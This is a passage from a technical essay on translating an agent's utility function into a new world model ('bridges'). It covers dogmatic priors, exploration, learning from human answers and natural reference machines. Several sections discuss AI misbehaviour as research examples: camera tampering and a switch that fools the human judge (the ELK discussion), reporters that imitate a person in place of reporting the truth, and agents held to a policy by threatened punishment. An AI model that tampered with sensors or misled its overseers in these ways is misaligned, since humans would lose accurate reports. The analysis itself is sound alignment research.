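Scores also depend on the choice of machine as badly as they do for AIXI. Let φ₀ be any deterministic computable bridge, and let φ₁ be a reversed bridge that sends a new state to an old state with utility 0 whenever φ₀ sends it to one with utility 1, and vice versa. A policy worth V under φ₀ is then worth 1 − V under φ₁, so the best policy for φ₀ is the worst for φ₁. Suppose the weights on each machine total 1, and one machine gives φ₀ a weight of 1 − ε while another gives φ₁ the same weight. The best translation on the first machine then yields a policy that scores within 2ε of the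 minimum on the second.

In the corridor, with the right end as the goal, let φ₀ be bridge 223. The reversed bridge can send new cells 1 to 4 to old cell 4, and new cell 5 to old cell 1. With ε = 0.01, the best policy under the first machine is to go to the right end and stay there. On the second machine, this policy averages at most 0.01 per step over a long life, while an agent that keeps away from the right end averages at least 0.99.

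### Where dominance works in the corridor

The reversed bridge does not match sensor readings, since it sends a cell with the reading "left end" to one with the reading "right end". If the class instead contains only the eight observation-matching bridges, they all give the new cells the same utilities, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, when the goal is the right end. Going there by the shortest route and staying is therefore best under every bridge, and it dominates every policy that spends less of its discounted time there. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that situations with a single best decision rule, like this one, are "rare and uninteresting". An agent's designer would still hope for this result, because nobody has to choose a prior.

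If the goal is old cell 2, agreement across the bridges gives less guidance. Both ends of the new corridor have utility 0 under all eight bridges. Each middle cell has utility 1 under four bridges and 0 under the other four, so every middle cell dominates both ends. But no middle cell dominates another, because only new cell 2 has utility 1 under bridge 233, only new cell 3 under bridge 323, and only new cell 4 under bridge 332.

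The agent has to keep moving, so it is worth comparing whole walks as well as cells. The table gives the average utility per step over a long life for the patrol from end to end, for a walk back and forth between new cells 2 and 4, and for a walk between new cells 2 and 3:

| Bridge | Patrol from end to end | Walk from cell 2 to cell 4 and back | Walk between cells 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
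| 223 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 232 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 233 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 322 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 323 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 332 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The walk from cell 2 to cell 4 and back dominates the patrol. It spends as much time as the patrol in new cells 2 and 4, and it spends more in new cell 3 because it never goes to the ends. Some walk among the middle cells likewise dominates any policy that keeps returning to an end or stays at one. The agent can't stand still in a middle cell, and each visit to new cell 2 or 4 is followed by a visit to an odd-numbered cell. So no policy can spend more than half its time in cells 2 and 4 together, or more than half in cell 3. A walk among the middle cells spends exactly half its time in cell 3 and can divide the other half between cells 2 and 4 in any proportion. It can therefore spend at least as much time as the other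 policy in each middle cell, and more in at least one.

Dominance gives no further guidance. A walk that never touches the ends spends all its time in the middle cells, so a rival can spend more time in one of them only by spending less in another, which is worse under some bridge. Of the two walks in the table, for example, the shorter is better under 223 and 233 but worse under 322 and 332.

No policy would dominate the patrol if the class also contained bridges whose utilities depend on the agent's history. One such bridge gives the middle cells a utility of 0 as soon as the agent leaves the patrol, so any walk that leaves it would do worse under that bridge. In the same way, extra environments kept the stubborn agent from being dominated. But an extra bridge can also break a tie and leave a policy dominated. If the class contains only bridge 232, no policy can average more than 1/2 per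 step over a long life, so none dominates the patrol. Once bridge 223 is added, the walk between cells 2 and 3 dominates it.

### The cost of a smaller class

Suppose each state has a fixed reading and the class contains every deterministic observation-matching bridge. Each new state can then be mapped to any old state with the same reading, independently of the other new states. A new state s therefore dominates another new state t only if the worst old state with s's reading is at least as good as the best old state with t's reading. If s and t have the same reading, this requires all old states with that reading to be equally good, in which case s and t always tie.

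So the preferences on which all these bridges agree are preferences among sensor readings. That is enough when the goal is the right end, which has its own reading, but not when the goal is old cell 2, which has the same reading as old cell 3.

A stricter test of structure gives more guidance. If the class contains only the bridges 223 and 233, new cell 2 dominates new cell 3, which dominates new cell 4, although all three have the same reading. Walking between new cells 2 and 3 then gives 1 per step under 223 and 1/2 under 233, and no policy does better under either bridge. This result still depends on the goal. If old cell 1 is also worth 1/2, walking between new cells 1 and 2 gives 3/4 per step under both bridges, while walking between new cells 2 and 3 still gives 1 under 223 and 1/2 under 233. Neither walk dominates the other, so the agent again needs a prior.

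The smaller the class, the more likely it is to leave out the right bridge. De Blanc says the agent should most plausibly stand at the right end, but adds that, "stretching plausibility a bit", it might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. A bridge that counts cells from the left would support this second answer. It sends new cell 4 to old cell 4, although their readings differ, and it could send new cell 5 to old cell 3. Observation matching excludes this bridge, and De Blanc's sum gives it an infinite penalty, so his method completely rules out an answer he considers only a little far-fetched.

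If that bridge is the correct one, an agent that stays at the right end scores nothing for the rest of its life, though it could have scored at every second step by moving in and out of new cell 4. The policy that dominated all others under the eight bridges is then as bad as possible, and the agent can never tell this from its readings.

Adding the bridge to the other eight would restore some caution, because staying at the right end is best under the eight old bridges but worst under the new one. Moving back and forth between new cells 4 and 5 brings 1/2 per step under all nine, so neither policy dominates the other. Dominance still rules out staying in new cells 1 to 3 forever. An agent that averages over the nine bridges should stay at the right end if the new bridge has less than half the weight.

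Leaving the truth out of the class is less of a problem for predictors. Hutter considers a case where the class omits the true distribution but contains another whose total Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth never exceeds a constant c. The usual limit on the predictor's total error then rises by at most c. A similar result holds for bridges if closeness is measured in utility. If some bridge in the class gives every new state a utility within δ of the right one, the best policy for that bridge falls short of the best possible by at most 2δ. This is little help in the corridor, where the utilities from all eight observation-matching bridges differ by the full 1 from those of the bridge that counts from the left at new cells 4 and 5.

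Choosing a bridge is what econometricians call an identification problem, because more sensor readings never distinguish between the rival bridges. Dominitz and Manski study such problems, which don't shrink as the sample grows. If many people refuse to state their income in a survey, for example, asking more people in the same way doesn't reveal what the silent ones earn. That takes a different kind of data, such as tax records, or an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but make them less credible. Observation matching is an assumption in Manski's sense, and so is the narrower choice of 223 and 233.

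## Do exploration or teaching correct a bad prior over bridges?

A dogmatic prior survives in AIXI because the agent never collects the evidence against it. Leike and Hutter mention several remedies, all of which make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. These remedies help an agent that is uncertain about its environment, but one that is uncertain about its bridge needs another kind of evidence. The obvious source is a person who can say what particular states are worth.

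### How extra exploration helps AIXI

The remedies aim to make the agent asymptotically optimal, which means that in every environment in a given class, the gap between its value and the best value still attainable from its present history goes to zero. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can fall short of optimality and extended the result to any fixed prior, so choosing better weights does not solve the problem.

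In Leike's version of the proof, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and another leads to a long stretch with hardly any reward. AIXI eventually stops trying the second action. But the class also contains an environment that behaves identically up to that point and then makes the second action better. In that environment, AIXI's value stays 1/2 below the best possible forever.

An agent has to keep exploring forever to catch such changes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines a strong form of asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to stop exploring eventually, and a weak form, which lets it explore forever but less and less often. In the class of deterministic computable environments, no agent achieves the strong form under any reasonable discounting, though Leike points out that this holds only for deterministic policies. Some agents achieve the weak form, for example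 when each step's reward is given a fixed fraction of the previous step's weight, but none is computable.

One of these remedies is Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which combines AIXI with a knowledge-seeking agent. A knowledge-seeking agent ignores rewards. In its better version, it chooses the policy that it expects will most reduce its uncertainty about the environment. An older version looks for percepts that are hard to predict, so random noise distracts it. The better version learns what would happen under policies it isn't following, which AIXI in general does not, but it collects rewards only by accident.

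BayesExp switches between the two. It calculates how much information it could gain within its effective horizon, the number of coming steps that carry nearly all of the remaining discount weight. If the amount is above a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon, because the reward may lie at the end of a long path. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would and checks again. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent never permanently rules out further exploration. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap averaged over its lifetime goes to zero, if the horizon grows slowly enough relative to the agent's age.

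Thompson sampling, which Leike studies in his thesis, is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for an effective horizon as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proves that the expected gap goes to zero whatever the discounting. With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, the agent draws the threatening environment ν_π about 99 times in 100. It will eventually depart from π on one of the other draws, and if hell doesn't follow, that refutes ν_π. This may take a hundred draws or more, whereas AIXI might never depart from π.

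According to Leike, the optimistic agents that Peter Sunehag and Hutter developed are also asymptotically optimal. Such an agent acts as if the most favourable hypothesis it hasn't yet ruled out were true. If the predicted reward doesn't arrive, it drops that hypothesis and moves on to the next.

### The price of trying everything

Exploration sacrifices reward even when nothing goes badly wrong. Leike describes a bandit with one safe arm, which always yields slightly less than 1, and n other arms, one of which yields 1 while the rest yield nothing. Suppose n is 1,000 and the safe arm yields 0.99. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that always takes the safe arm falls 10 short of the best possible total. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the good one, and falls about 500 short.

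A trap does much more harm. Suppose that in one possible environment, action 0 leads to a reward of 0 forever and action 1 to a reward of 1 forever, and that in another the two actions are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, it gets no reward in one of the two environments. Its regret there, meaning its shortfall in total reward from the best policy, grows in proportion to time. Leike shows that if the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes and the discounting is well behaved, an agent whose expected gap goes to zero also has an average regret per step that goes to zero.

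When recovery is impossible, an asymptotically optimal agent has to enter every trap, since any of them might contain high reward. Once trapped, it satisfies the definition trivially, because all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) treats this as a more serious result than the known one about regret, because asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement and still leads the agent into traps. Low regret requires an agent to do as well as was possible from the beginning, while asymptotic optimality requires only that it eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up.

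In the LessWrong discussion of Leike and Hutter's result, one commenter proposed a learning phase in which a human operator would override the agent's controls and make it take many different actions, so that it could learn that the threatened hell does not exist. The commenter expected all universal priors to lead to the same beliefs after a long enough phase, but granted that a ridiculous prior would require an extremely long one.

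Another commenter asked how the operator would know when to end the learning phase. A prior might give a large weight to an environment just like ours except that many good things happen if the sun blows up. Training could not correct this belief, and the agent might act on it later. The commenter added that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced. A learning phase would be useful only for priors known to become good after a certain amount of forced exploration, and nobody had proposed such a prior.

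The objection is sound where the environment has traps. An operator who refuses to test an action because it might be disastrous is relying on their own prior, and overriding the agent's controls doesn't give the agent the benefit of that prior. In an environment that allows recovery, the operator can try everything, and the proposal looks much better.

### Exploration gives no information about bridges

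None of these methods can correct a prior over bridges, even in a world without traps. Rival bridges from the same new model give every reading the same probability, so the expected information gain about the bridge is zero for every policy. A knowledge-seeking agent would map the five-cell corridor and then have nothing left to investigate. BayesExp would explore until it knew the corridor well enough, then maximise the translated utility given by its initial prior over bridges.

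If an agent uses Thompson sampling over bridges as well as environments and starts with 99% of the weight on bridge 332, it will act on 332 about 99% of the time for the rest of its life. When it occasionally draws another bridge, this only changes its goal, whereas drawing another environment can serve as an experiment.

An optimistic agent does worst. Suppose the goal is old cell 2 and the agent considers all eight observation-matching bridges. Three of them, 222, 223 and 322, allow it to score at every step, so an optimist will adopt one of those. If it adopts 322 and walks between new cells 3 and 4 when 233 is the right bridge, it scores nothing. It can't detect the mistake, because its readings would be the same if 322 were right. If the class contains all computable bridges, the optimist can adopt one that maps every new state to the best old state, and then it has no reason to do anything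 because it regards the world as perfect.

### What a person's answers can do

A person who judges particular states can supply information that the sensor can't. Suppose every old state has utility 0 or 1, and the person says whether a given new state s has utility 1. A deterministic bridge φ predicts "yes" if U(φ(s)) = 1 and "no" otherwise. Bridges that predict all the same sensor readings can therefore predict different answers from the person.

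If the answers contain no mistakes and some bridge in the class predicts all of them, there is a simple limit on the agent's errors. Before each answer, the agent takes a vote among the bridges that have been right so far, counting each by its weight, and predicts the answer with more weight behind it. Afterwards it discards every bridge that was wrong. When the agent makes an error, the discarded bridges had at least half of the remaining weight. The weights total at most 1 at the start, so after m errors at most 2^(−m) is left. But the right bridge is never discarded, so its weight w is still there. Therefore

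w ≤ 2^(−m), and so m ≤ log₂(1/w).

For bridges, this bound seems to be unpublished, but the reasoning is the same as for Solomonoff's predictor.

Under the standard prior, a bridge with a 40-bit program has a weight of 2^(−40), so the agent makes at most 40 errors. If a designer imposes a dogma with ε = 2^(−10), the weight of the right bridge is still at least 2^(−50), and the bound rises to 50. Similarly, a change of machine that lengthens the program by c bits raises the bound by at most c. The invariance theorem limits the effect of such a change on prediction in the same way, and the limit extends to bridges when the agent receives correct answers.

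The extra ten errors are a worst case. If the designer puts all the favoured weight on a single bridge φ₀, the agent follows φ₀ until its first wrong prediction and then discards it. The other bridges keep their original relative weights, so at most 40 more errors can follow, and the dogma adds only one. To add more, the designer would have to spread the weight over many wrong bridges that the answers eliminate only gradually.

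In one corridor case, the goal is old cell 2, the correct bridge is 223, and the prior puts 99% of its weight on 332. The agent therefore expects to hear that new cell 2 has utility 0. The person says it has utility 1, which eliminates 332 and the three other bridges that send new cell 2 to old cell 3. The four remaining bridges have equal weight, and together they give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and new cells 3 and 4 a utility of ½ each. The agent now does best by walking between new cells 2 and 3, which is also the best walk under 223.

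The bound depends on averaging, or at least on a weighted vote. Under selection, the agent instead predicts with the heaviest bridge that has been right so far, so each error may eliminate only one bridge, which is at least as heavy as the right one. The number of errors can be as high as 1/w − 1, which is about a trillion for a 40-bit bridge. This could happen if the machine gave at least as much weight to a huge number of other bridges, each wrong about a different single state. A vote would get all of those states right, because the other bridges would outvote the mistaken one.

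### Which answers the agent needs

The bound limits how many errors the agent makes, but not when it makes them. If the answers stop after the agent has made 30 of its 40 possible errors, it may still be wrong about other states. Without answers, it discards nothing when it is wrong, so it can repeat the same mistake without limit.

The answers must also cover the states that matter. In the corridor with the right end as the goal, a designer who is unsure about the bridge that counts cells from the left can leave it in the class and ask about new cell 5. That one answer determines whether the agent stands at the end or steps in and out of new cell 4. Answers about new cells 1 to 3 would not help.

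Answers about obedient histories can't rule out punishing bridges either, because these bridges agree with their ordinary counterparts as long as the agent follows the chosen policy π. A single answer that a disobedient history is worth 1 eliminates every bridge that gives utility 0 to all disobedient histories. The agent doesn't have to disobey to get this answer, because the person can judge a history from a description. This is an advantage over exploration, where AIXI can test the threat of hell only by risking it. But other punishing bridges might apply the punishment later, or only for certain acts, and the agent would need answers about those cases too.

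Programmers who don't understand the model their agent has learned would struggle to answer questions about its states. Even in the corridor, a person asked whether new cell 3 is the old cell 2 may have no better basis for an answer than de Blanc's method provides.

If the agent discards every bridge that contradicts an answer, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the right bridge. The agent can avoid this by assuming that each answer has, say, a 10% chance of being wrong. An answer that separates two bridges then shifts the odds between them by a factor of 9. To overcome odds of 1,024 to 1 against it, the right bridge needs four more answers in its favour than against it, since 9³ is 729 and 9⁴ is 6,561. This method corrects occasional mistakes, but if a person is wrong about one kind of state every time, more answers only strengthen the bridges that copy the mistake.

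### Bridges that predict the person

Suppose new cell 1 of the corridor contains a switch, and while the switch is on, the sensor reads "right end" in every cell. The new model then has ten states, one for each combination of cell and switch setting. The goal is the right end, and the person who answers the questions sees only the sensor reading. One bridge maps each state according to the agent's real location. Another maps a state to old cell 4 whenever the person would say the agent is at the right end.

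If the switch is off during all the questions, both bridges predict every answer, so the prior decides between them. The bridge that predicts the person may well have the shorter program, because it depends only on the reading. Under this bridge, turning on the switch makes every cell as good as the right end. Asking more questions with the switch on makes things worse, because the person is fooled and the answers eliminate the bridge that goes by location. Observation matching doesn't help either, because it requires every state with the reading "right end" to map to old cell 4, which excludes the correct bridge before the first question.

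*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for machine learning. A model learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally even though the predicted video looks fine, so the task is to get the model to report that information. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning a map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is very close to the problem of choosing a bridge.

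In a typical example, people want to know whether a diamond is safe. They answer this question in situations simple enough for them to judge, and a second component, the reporter, learns to give the same answers from the model's internal state. A reporter that translates this state directly into human terms fits all the answers, but so does one that works out what a person watching a video of the diamond would believe. The two differ only when the video would mislead the person, and the training answers don't include those cases.

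One idea for separating reporters that translate from those that imitate a person is to reward answers that vary more, or that respond more to changes in the model's state. A reporter that imitates a person can miss differences that don't appear on camera, so its answers should vary less. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers then vary enough to earn the reward, but they still don't report what happened. If imitating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick is simpler than translating too, so a preference for short programs does not remove it.

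Another proposal, *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, changes the predictor instead, requiring it to make its predictions through human concepts. A reporter that only imitates a person throws away information, so the predictions get worse whenever they depend on something the person wouldn't have noticed. The proposal assumes that a direct translation into human concepts loses nothing. That assumption fails in the corridor, even without the switch, because every deterministic bridge from five cells to four sends at least two new cells to the same old cell. Even with the right bridge, an agent that had to predict its readings from the old cell alone would do worse than one that used the five-cell model. The loss in accuracy is likely to be larger the better the new model is.

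### Can behaviour reveal what a person values?

An agent could also watch what people do, without asking them anything. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour is not enough to determine what a person wants, and argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They assume the observer knows the person's environment completely and knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every state. The observer must then split the policy into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible if p(R) is the person's actual policy.

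Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. If a person in the corridor always walks right, she may want to reach the right end and plan well, or want to avoid it and choose the worst action every time. She may also want nothing and walk right anyway, or value each step to the right for its own sake. All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so more observation can't distinguish them, just as more readings can't distinguish two bridges. Drawing on an earlier theorem, the paper adds that whatever policy the observer then adopts on the person's behalf, some reward function makes that policy's regret at least half the worst possible.

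Mindermann and Armstrong show why simplicity doesn't rule out the silly explanations. Given any compatible pair, a short program can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function. Another short program can turn that policy into a degenerate pair, such as a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always produces the policy. If the programming language can express these operations briefly, the degenerate pair is therefore at most a few bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. The degenerate pair resembles the very short bridge that sends every new state to the same old state.

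A similar step reverses the person's values. If (p, R) is compatible, so is the pair that flips the sign of every reward and reverses the planner's aim. The two sign changes cancel, and adding them takes very little code. So the prior gives similar weight to the hypothesis that the person wants something and the hypothesis that she wants the opposite and is consistently bad at getting it.

The paper also conjectures that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the degenerate ones. Its evidence is the detail needed to say how strongly each human bias operates, and the disagreements between cultures, and even within one person, about what counts as rational. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible explanation were among the shortest, its reversed version would be about as short.

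The result does depend on the language. Mindermann and Armstrong note that one could build a language in which the correct pair has the program "0" and every other pair has an extremely long one. This language would give a dogmatic prior that favours the truth, but its builder would already have to know the correct pair.

Translating a utility function leaves less in doubt, because the old utility function is given and only its translation is uncertain. But a person's answers about new states are also behaviour. Suppose one bridge assigns a state a value of 1, and we assume that the person answers truthfully. A reversed bridge predicts the same answers if we assume instead that she always says the opposite of the truth. The limit of 40 errors depends on excluding this second combination in advance.

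Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind normative, and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. They don't consider the task hopeless, because many possible assumptions are weaker than perfect rationality but stronger than simplicity alone. They cite a 2019 conference submission on people with unknown biases as a promising first attempt. Its method starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts the planner to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes. Starting with a nearly rational planner rules out the interpretation that the person always chooses the worst action, which assuming only simplicity couldn't do.

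## Can the bad priors be excluded by requiring a natural machine?

All the bad priors so far come from strange machines, so requiring an ordinary machine might exclude them. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their indifference and dogmatic priors are unnatural, and hope that such examples can guide the search for a natural machine. Such a requirement needs a test that ordinary programming languages pass and the bad machines fail. One obvious candidate is to measure the size of the compilers that translate between a machine and an ordinary one.

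### What a bad machine costs

Let U be a good machine and U′ a bad one. One compiler runs U's programs on U′, and another runs the programs of U′ on U. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the length of both compilers. Running U's programs on the indifference machine takes at most m extra bits, where m is the agent's lifetime in steps, because putting m zeros in front of a program leaves the actions unchanged. Running them on the dogmatic machine takes at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01.

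A seven-bit version is easy to build. If a program starts with seven zeros, U′ runs the rest as U would. If it starts with any of the other 127 strings of seven bits, U′ runs the rest as U would only while the agent follows the policy π, and sends the agent to hell once it departs. The threatening environment then has 127/128 of the weight, so departing is worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008. (The mixture in Leike and Hutter's proof gives ξ a weight of ε/2, which would take 8 bits, but it leaves almost half of the total weight unused.)

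In the other direction, a compiler on U has to describe U′. When U′ is the dogmatic machine, the description takes at most K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) bits plus a constant, where K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself. For a policy like "always take action 0", K(π) is very small.

No one appears to have worked out these bit counts for bridges, but the method is the same. Let V be an ordinary machine that prints bridges. The relabelling machine, which rotates the n old states, needs a block of log₂ n bits, rounded up, to pick the rotation by zero. A dogmatic machine for averaging can again print the favoured bridge φ₀ for all but one of the 128 seven-bit opening strings, provided that every program that prints a bridge counts towards its weight. For selection, one bit is enough. The machine prints φ₀ if the program is "1", and if the program starts with "0" it runs the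 rest on V. No other bridge then has a one-bit program.

| Bad machine | Extra bits for a good machine's programs on it | Extra bits for its programs on the good machine, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | m | K(U) + K(m) |
| Dogmatic, policy π | log₂(1/ε) | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) |
| Relabelling, n old states | log₂ n | K(V) + K(n) |
| Dogmatic bridge, averaging | log₂(1/ε) | K(V) + K(φ₀) + K(ε) |
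| Dogmatic bridge, selection | 1 | K(V) + K(φ₀) |

A limit on compiler size would exclude the indifference machine for an agent with a long life, since a lifetime of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 bits. The other machines need only short compilers, however long the agent lives. The relabelling machine needs 2 bits in the corridor and 20 bits for a million old states. Twenty bits are also enough to hold AIXI to any policy from which it expects an average reward above one millionth.

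Limiting the length of both compilers would also exclude dogmas that are complicated to describe. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example: a machine that prints a particular string of a million coin flips when its program is "0", and runs ordinary programs when they are preceded by a "1". This raises the string's weight from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than ½. Ordinary programs need only one extra bit on this machine, but an ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. The limit would not exclude a machine that favours "always take action 0" or bridge 332, because both have short descriptions.

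### Ordinary machines are further apart

*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects several views on how much reasonable machines differ. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one machine without being arbitrary, but guessed that the complexity values from reasonable candidates would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would be good enough for measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*. Leonid Levin pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only a difference of tens of bits is acceptable in practice.

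Actual constructions show roughly how large the constants can be. John Tromp compressed a universal program in combinatory logic, a minimal programming language, to 425 bits. On his machine, a standard inequality about the complexity of pairs still has a constant of 1,876 bits. Bauwens and colleagues also note that interpreters for languages like Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes, and from this rough analogy they suggest constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

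By any of these figures, a limit loose enough to admit two ordinary languages would probably also admit simple dogmatic versions of both. Compiler size can reveal a machine with a lot of strange data built in, but a seven-bit prefix adds too little to the size to be noticeable.

Levin's stricter standard applies to bridges, because their weights have the form 2^(−K) and sensor readings don't correct them. Sometimes even tens of bits are too many.

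A bridge that is selected on one machine will still be selected on another if it leads all its rivals by more than 2c bits, where c is the most that the change of machine can alter any bridge's complexity. This is because its own program grows by at most c bits and a rival's shrinks by at most c. If c is 425, a lead of more than 850 bits is enough. In the corridor, the lead of 223 over 233 was one bit.

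Even a change that looks trivial can remove such a lead. Bauwens and colleagues make every program length even by putting 1 in front of each program of odd length and 01 in front of each program of even length. They show that some universal machine gives exactly the resulting complexities. No program grows by more than two bits, but the complexity of bridge 223 rises from 10 bits to 12 and that of bridge 233 from 11 bits to 12. The two bridges then tie, and the agent needs a tie-breaking rule.

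With averaging, the damage is gradual but can be just as large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the average guarantees for predictors trained to imitate a universal mixture keep the same form after a change of machine. But the constants in those guarantees can be large, because the weight of a hypothesis can change by a factor of up to 4^c. The odds between two bridges can change by the same factor, which is 16,384 for c = 7. A bridge with 99.9% of the weight against a single rival could fall to about 6%.

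Statistics has a similar problem. One can measure how strongly an event counts against a chance hypothesis by multiplying the event's probability under that hypothesis by 2^C, where C is the event's complexity. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of turning this measure into a formal standard of proof for courts, because nobody can fix C precisely enough.

### Attempts to define a natural machine

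Requiring short compilers in both directions also has a problem in principle. As Leike and Hutter point out, it only moves the choice to the reference machine against which others are measured. If the reference machine were dogmatic, it would pass the test perfectly, and the machines most similar to it would pass more easily than any ordinary programming language.

Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He proposed that unnatural machines, such as the one that stores a million coin flips, are hard to imitate. Suppose a universal machine reads random bits one at a time. After reading some bits, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so the successive bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. The walk avoids any bit that would lead to a machine that isn't universal. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, these frequencies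 would be the same from any starting point and could serve as a measure of naturalness.

Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists. He constructed a sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which machine M_i reads i bits. If all of them are 0, it turns into an ordinary machine; otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). The chances of moving up the sequence are ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, and their infinite product is about 0.289. A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 28% chance of never coming back, which is enough to make the long-run frequency of every machine zero. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

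Some smaller sets of machines do have a stable distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one fixed universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. If the string has 10 bits, the fixed machine gets a probability of at least 1/1,024. But someone has to choose the string and the fixed machine, and different choices give different distributions.

Müller also argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave at least one ambiguity, because one can always rename the objects that the output strings describe. With bridges, for example, we can take every machine that prints them and rotate all its destinations by one old state. The rotated machines imitate each other as easily as the originals, so no test based on imitation can single out the originals. But if bridge 223 was the shortest in the corridor, its rotated version is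 now the shortest, and an agent that wants to be at the right end will step in and out of new cell 4. A structural test can reject the rotated bridge, but it does so by comparing the two models, without using the naturalness of the machine.

Leike and Hutter also mention symmetric priors, which give a policy of random actions a score of exactly ½. If no environment ever ends, a prior can achieve this by giving every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. This looks like a good defence against dogma, since every hell has the same weight as a heaven that gives a reward of 1 forever.

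The symmetry defence fails. One counterexample is an environment that copies a symmetric universal mixture as long as the agent always takes action 0. An agent that takes any other action after its first reward goes to hell if that reward was above ½ and to heaven if it was below. Reversing all the rewards leaves this environment unchanged, so a symmetric prior can put 99% of its weight on it. An agent whose first reward is 1 then has as strong an incentive to keep taking action 0 as before. For bridges, symmetry is itself harmful, because a prior that treats utilities u and 1 − u alike gives every new state an expected utility of ½.

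A more modest proposal is to agree on a machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a "Schelling point" machine, one that stands out enough for people to settle on it. Everyone could still write programs in their favourite language by adding an interpreter that runs on the shared machine. Such conventions have not caught on so far. Levin and Gregory Chaitin each specified a concrete universal machine decades ago, but according to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody else seems to have made essential use of either.

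A convention would be useful because people who translate the same utility function would get the same answer, but that answer could still be wrong. If the shared machine happens to encode a 2 in fewer bits than a 3, everyone will agree on a bridge for a reason unrelated to corridors.

Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young finds that averaging the predictions of universal machines under a prior gives the same class of priors as using one machine at a time, so an average over all machines with arbitrary weights can still be dogmatic. He regards this as a partial answer to Hutter's question about natural machines, because any helpful class of machines would have to restrict the weights in some way.

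The opposite approach is to accept that no machine is special. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a theory that makes only the predictions that are the same on every universal machine. Applying this rule to averaging over bridges gives dominance again, because for any bridge, some machine gives that bridge nearly all the weight. The preferences that hold on every machine are the ones that no bridge contradicts, and no such preferences exist when the class contains all computable bridges.

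### Convergence and computation

Even for prediction, the usual defence of the universal prior is weaker than it looks. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) says the choice of machine is widely seen as a main challenge to Solomonoff's theory, and stresses that two machines can make very different predictions even when the ratio between their weights is bounded. Once a sequence is given, one can choose two machines that make the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it as extreme as one likes.

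Defenders of the theory answer that predictors on different machines converge as data accumulate. A separate objection is that no program can compute the universal prior, and they answer that programs can approximate it. Defenders can't rely on both answers, because computable approximations need not converge.

The reason is a diagonal argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the bit that the predictor considers less likely, or 0 if it considers both equally likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above ½. But if the sequence occurs, another computable predictor that gave it positive weight at the start becomes almost certain of every next bit.

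Both could approximate a universal prior, even the same one. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore convergence, but it would mean deciding in advance that certain computable patterns never occur. The universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. A defender therefore has to give up either guaranteed convergence or a prior that a computer could use.

The convergence answer was never available to an agent choosing a bridge, since its readings don't distinguish the rival bridges. Approximation also adds another arbitrary decision, which is how long to search. The agent can't compute K in general, so it has to use the shortest programs it has found when it stops. If the shortest program for one bridge runs for a very long time before printing anything, a brief search will miss it, and the agent may choose a different bridge than it would after a longer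 search.

### An adversary inside an ordinary prior

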